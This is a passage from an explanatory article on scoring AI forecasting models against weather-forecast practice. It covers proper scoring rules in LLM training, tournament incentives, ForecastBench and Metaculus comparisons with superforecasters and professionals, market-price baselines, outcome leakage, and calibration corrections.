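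The Brier-trained model had excellent calibration but modest resolution. Its Brier score was 0.21, and giving 62% confidence every time would have scored about 0.24, so its skill was only about 11%.

The choice of proper score also affects what a model learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same 120-billion-parameter model with five strictly proper scores. The model forecast real events, such as elections and tariff decisions, from news available 7 to 90 days beforehand. The researchers tested it on 965 events that they had kept out of training:

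| Training score | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 11.0 points | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 points | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 points | 0.741 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 points | 0.737 |

The Beta(8,8) score penalizes errors mainly near 50%, so it barely rewards a model for distinguishing an unlikely event from a very unlikely one. Like the others, it is a proper score, but the model trained on it remained poorly calibrated. The difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores is less certain. The main comparison used one training run per score, and when the researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic training with three runs each, small differences in overall performance varied from run to run.

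An AUROC can mislead when it combines easy and hard subjects. A model might give 90% confidence to every arithmetic answer and 30% to every physics answer. If arithmetic is easier, the combined AUROC will look good, although the model's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either subject. Pooling forecasts from different weather stations creates false skill in the same way, and the remedy is again to calculate the score for each subject before averaging.

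### Contests between forecasts

Contests for first place can make weather forecasters exaggerate even under a proper score. A similar problem can arise in AI training. For each question, Turtel and colleagues had the model produce eight forecasts and rewarded those that scored better than the group's average. Subtracting the average does no harm, just as subtracting the MOS score did not change a weather forecaster's best report. But the common version of the method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

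Suppose an event has a 30% chance, and a group contains forecasts of 25% and 35%. Neither is closer to the truth. The table shows the reward for the 35% forecast:

| Reward for the 35% forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier advantage over the group | +0.07 | −0.03 | 0 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | −0.4 |

After the division, the higher forecast loses on average because the event happens less than half the time. A forecast of 15% would lose to one of 5% by the same amount, although 15% is closer to the truth. Training would push the forecasts toward 0%, as the absolute-error score does. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the score's incentives. They also left out a common penalty for moving away from the original model, because training would then have balanced accuracy against staying close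 to that model.

Public contests seem to do less harm than the theory might suggest. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasting bots, with prizes of about $50,000. According to *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* (2026), the scoring compares each forecast with the geometric mean of its rivals' forecasts. On a logarithmic scale, this amounts to subtracting the rivals' average score, so a bot still gets its best average result by forecasting honestly.

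*AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, found that 38% of the winners in the fall 2025 tournament set limits on how close to 0% or 100% their forecasts could go. Such limits were more common among the top 15 (47%) than in the lower half of the winners (29%). If the prizes encouraged exaggeration, the best bots should instead give more extreme forecasts. A bot that misreads a question can give 99% to something that won't happen, and one such error can erase a season's gains. A limit is therefore more like a correction for errors the developer expects than like hedging. This is only a correlation, though, and developers who set limits may also be more careful in other ways.

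Luck still makes high rankings and large winnings hard to interpret. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a company founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market, where people bet on events. We can't tell how much of that was skill without knowing how many others tried and lost. Average scores over many shared questions are better evidence of skill.

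### What an AI forecaster has to beat

Cole had negative skill against climatology and positive skill against random guesses. An AI forecaster's skill can depend just as much on the reference. The simplest reference is the usual frequency of the event. In the training data of Turtel and colleagues, 27% of the events happened. Forecasting 27% for every test question would have scored 0.204. Against that reference, the untrained model had a skill of about 9% and the Brier-trained one about 19%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from a prediction market, also compares them with the usual frequency.

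Comparisons with people are more ambitious. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts, compares them with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's Brier score at 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

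The human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems had kept improving while the human results were not updated, and that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

Metaculus avoids the problem by recruiting professional forecasters for every tournament, and it hides their forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average difference per question between a team of the ten best bots and the professionals:

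| Tournament | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Together with ForecastBench, these results show that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions in these tournaments. In 2025, de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company, thought that models could not compete with top forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

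A market price is a harder reference. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the price from ten days before the forecast is due, much as local weather forecasters see the guidance before they decide. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, calculated what a forecaster would get by copying it. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always saying 50% gives about 50, the results were:

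| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The market price raised the models' results by about 16 points, but they would have done better by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters did when Dominus tested each individually. A leaderboard that doesn't include the copied price for comparison could make a model look like a good forecaster when most of its success comes from the market.

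The index also changed over time for reasons unrelated to the forecasters. The superforecasters' result fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts, because the pool of market questions had become harder. Weather services had the same problem with raw scores in wet and dry seasons.

Scoring an AI system against a good reference forecast can leave it little room to show skill. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that an AI system can improve on a busy, well-calibrated market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score. Detecting a gain that small takes many questions. Also, most questions people ask a language model have no market price to compare against.

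### Returning outcomes quickly

The forecasters at Zierikzee gave better percentages after seeing their first year's results. AI developers can make similar corrections with very little data. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) tested a model that sorts customers' messages into 77 types. The model was right 97.5% of the time when it gave full confidence, but only 44% of the time when it gave 60–70%. A single adjustment, fitted to 50 messages with known answers, cut the calibration error by a third. The Metaculus review reports that a similar correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, as much as removing a constant bias of about 13 percentage points would.

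Questions about world events often take months to resolve. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a new system to its main leaderboard, but it publishes preliminary results after about ten days, using questions generated from databases. Metaculus offers a series of automatically written questions with short deadlines, and 54% of the bot makers it surveyed found the series useful for improving their bots.

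Developers can get outcomes immediately by asking about past events, as Turtel and colleagues did, if they hide everything published after the forecast date from the model. The outcome can still leak through the model's training data or through a search that returns a later article. Telling the model to ignore the outcome is not enough. The Metaculus review cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to answer as if they had not seen the outcome.

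Relying on fast feedback also favors questions that resolve quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that language models may have an advantage on database questions, which depend on looking up figures and past frequencies. A model's good record on those questions after ten days is weak evidence that it can forecast a new kind of political crisis, and even weaker evidence that it can forecast events ten years away.

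### Where the comparison with rain breaks down

Rain is unusually easy to define. When Turtel and colleagues asked whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a certain date, they needed a paragraph to exclude informal understandings and one-sided pauses. They discarded questions without a clear outcome, so their results do not cover the vague questions that people often ask. Longer answers are even harder to score. Kalai and colleagues point out that a biography can contain several falsehoods, and that an answer about cellphones may be wrong only because the user meant landlines.

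Weather services also score their forecasts for every day, wet or dry, whereas someone has to choose the questions for an AI test. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench includes questions unlike those its clients bring, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Dominus found that half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders were already nearly sure of the answers. A model could be well calibrated on such a set but badly calibrated on the questions that matter to its users.

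Weather forecasters predict events that haven't happened yet, whereas a language model may have seen the answers to a published knowledge test during training. If so, its confidence will look better than it would on new questions. ForecastBench avoids this by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, as Epoch AI explains.

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a widely read AI forecast that a bank will fail could prompt withdrawals that make it fail. An AI system that forecasts its own success at a job can also influence the outcome. In other cases, the system's choice determines which outcome can be observed. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a program that sends a message to one department. The result shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other department would have been.

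The largest difference between scoring human forecasters and scoring AI systems is that a forecaster can ignore the score, while training on it changes a model's answers, its confidence and the connection between them. The proof that honesty gives the best expected score assumes the forecaster already has a belief, so it can't be used to predict what a model will learn from a limited set of examples. The proof holds for all five scores that Turtel and colleagues used, but training on those scores produced models with different errors.

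Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, but historians can't examine a forecaster's thoughts. Damani and colleagues cite work that found more information about whether an answer was true in those calculations than in the model's output. Their simple attempt to derive a confidence from the calculations did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.55 on the original task. A better method might show that those calculations contain information about the model's errors that its stated confidence leaves out.
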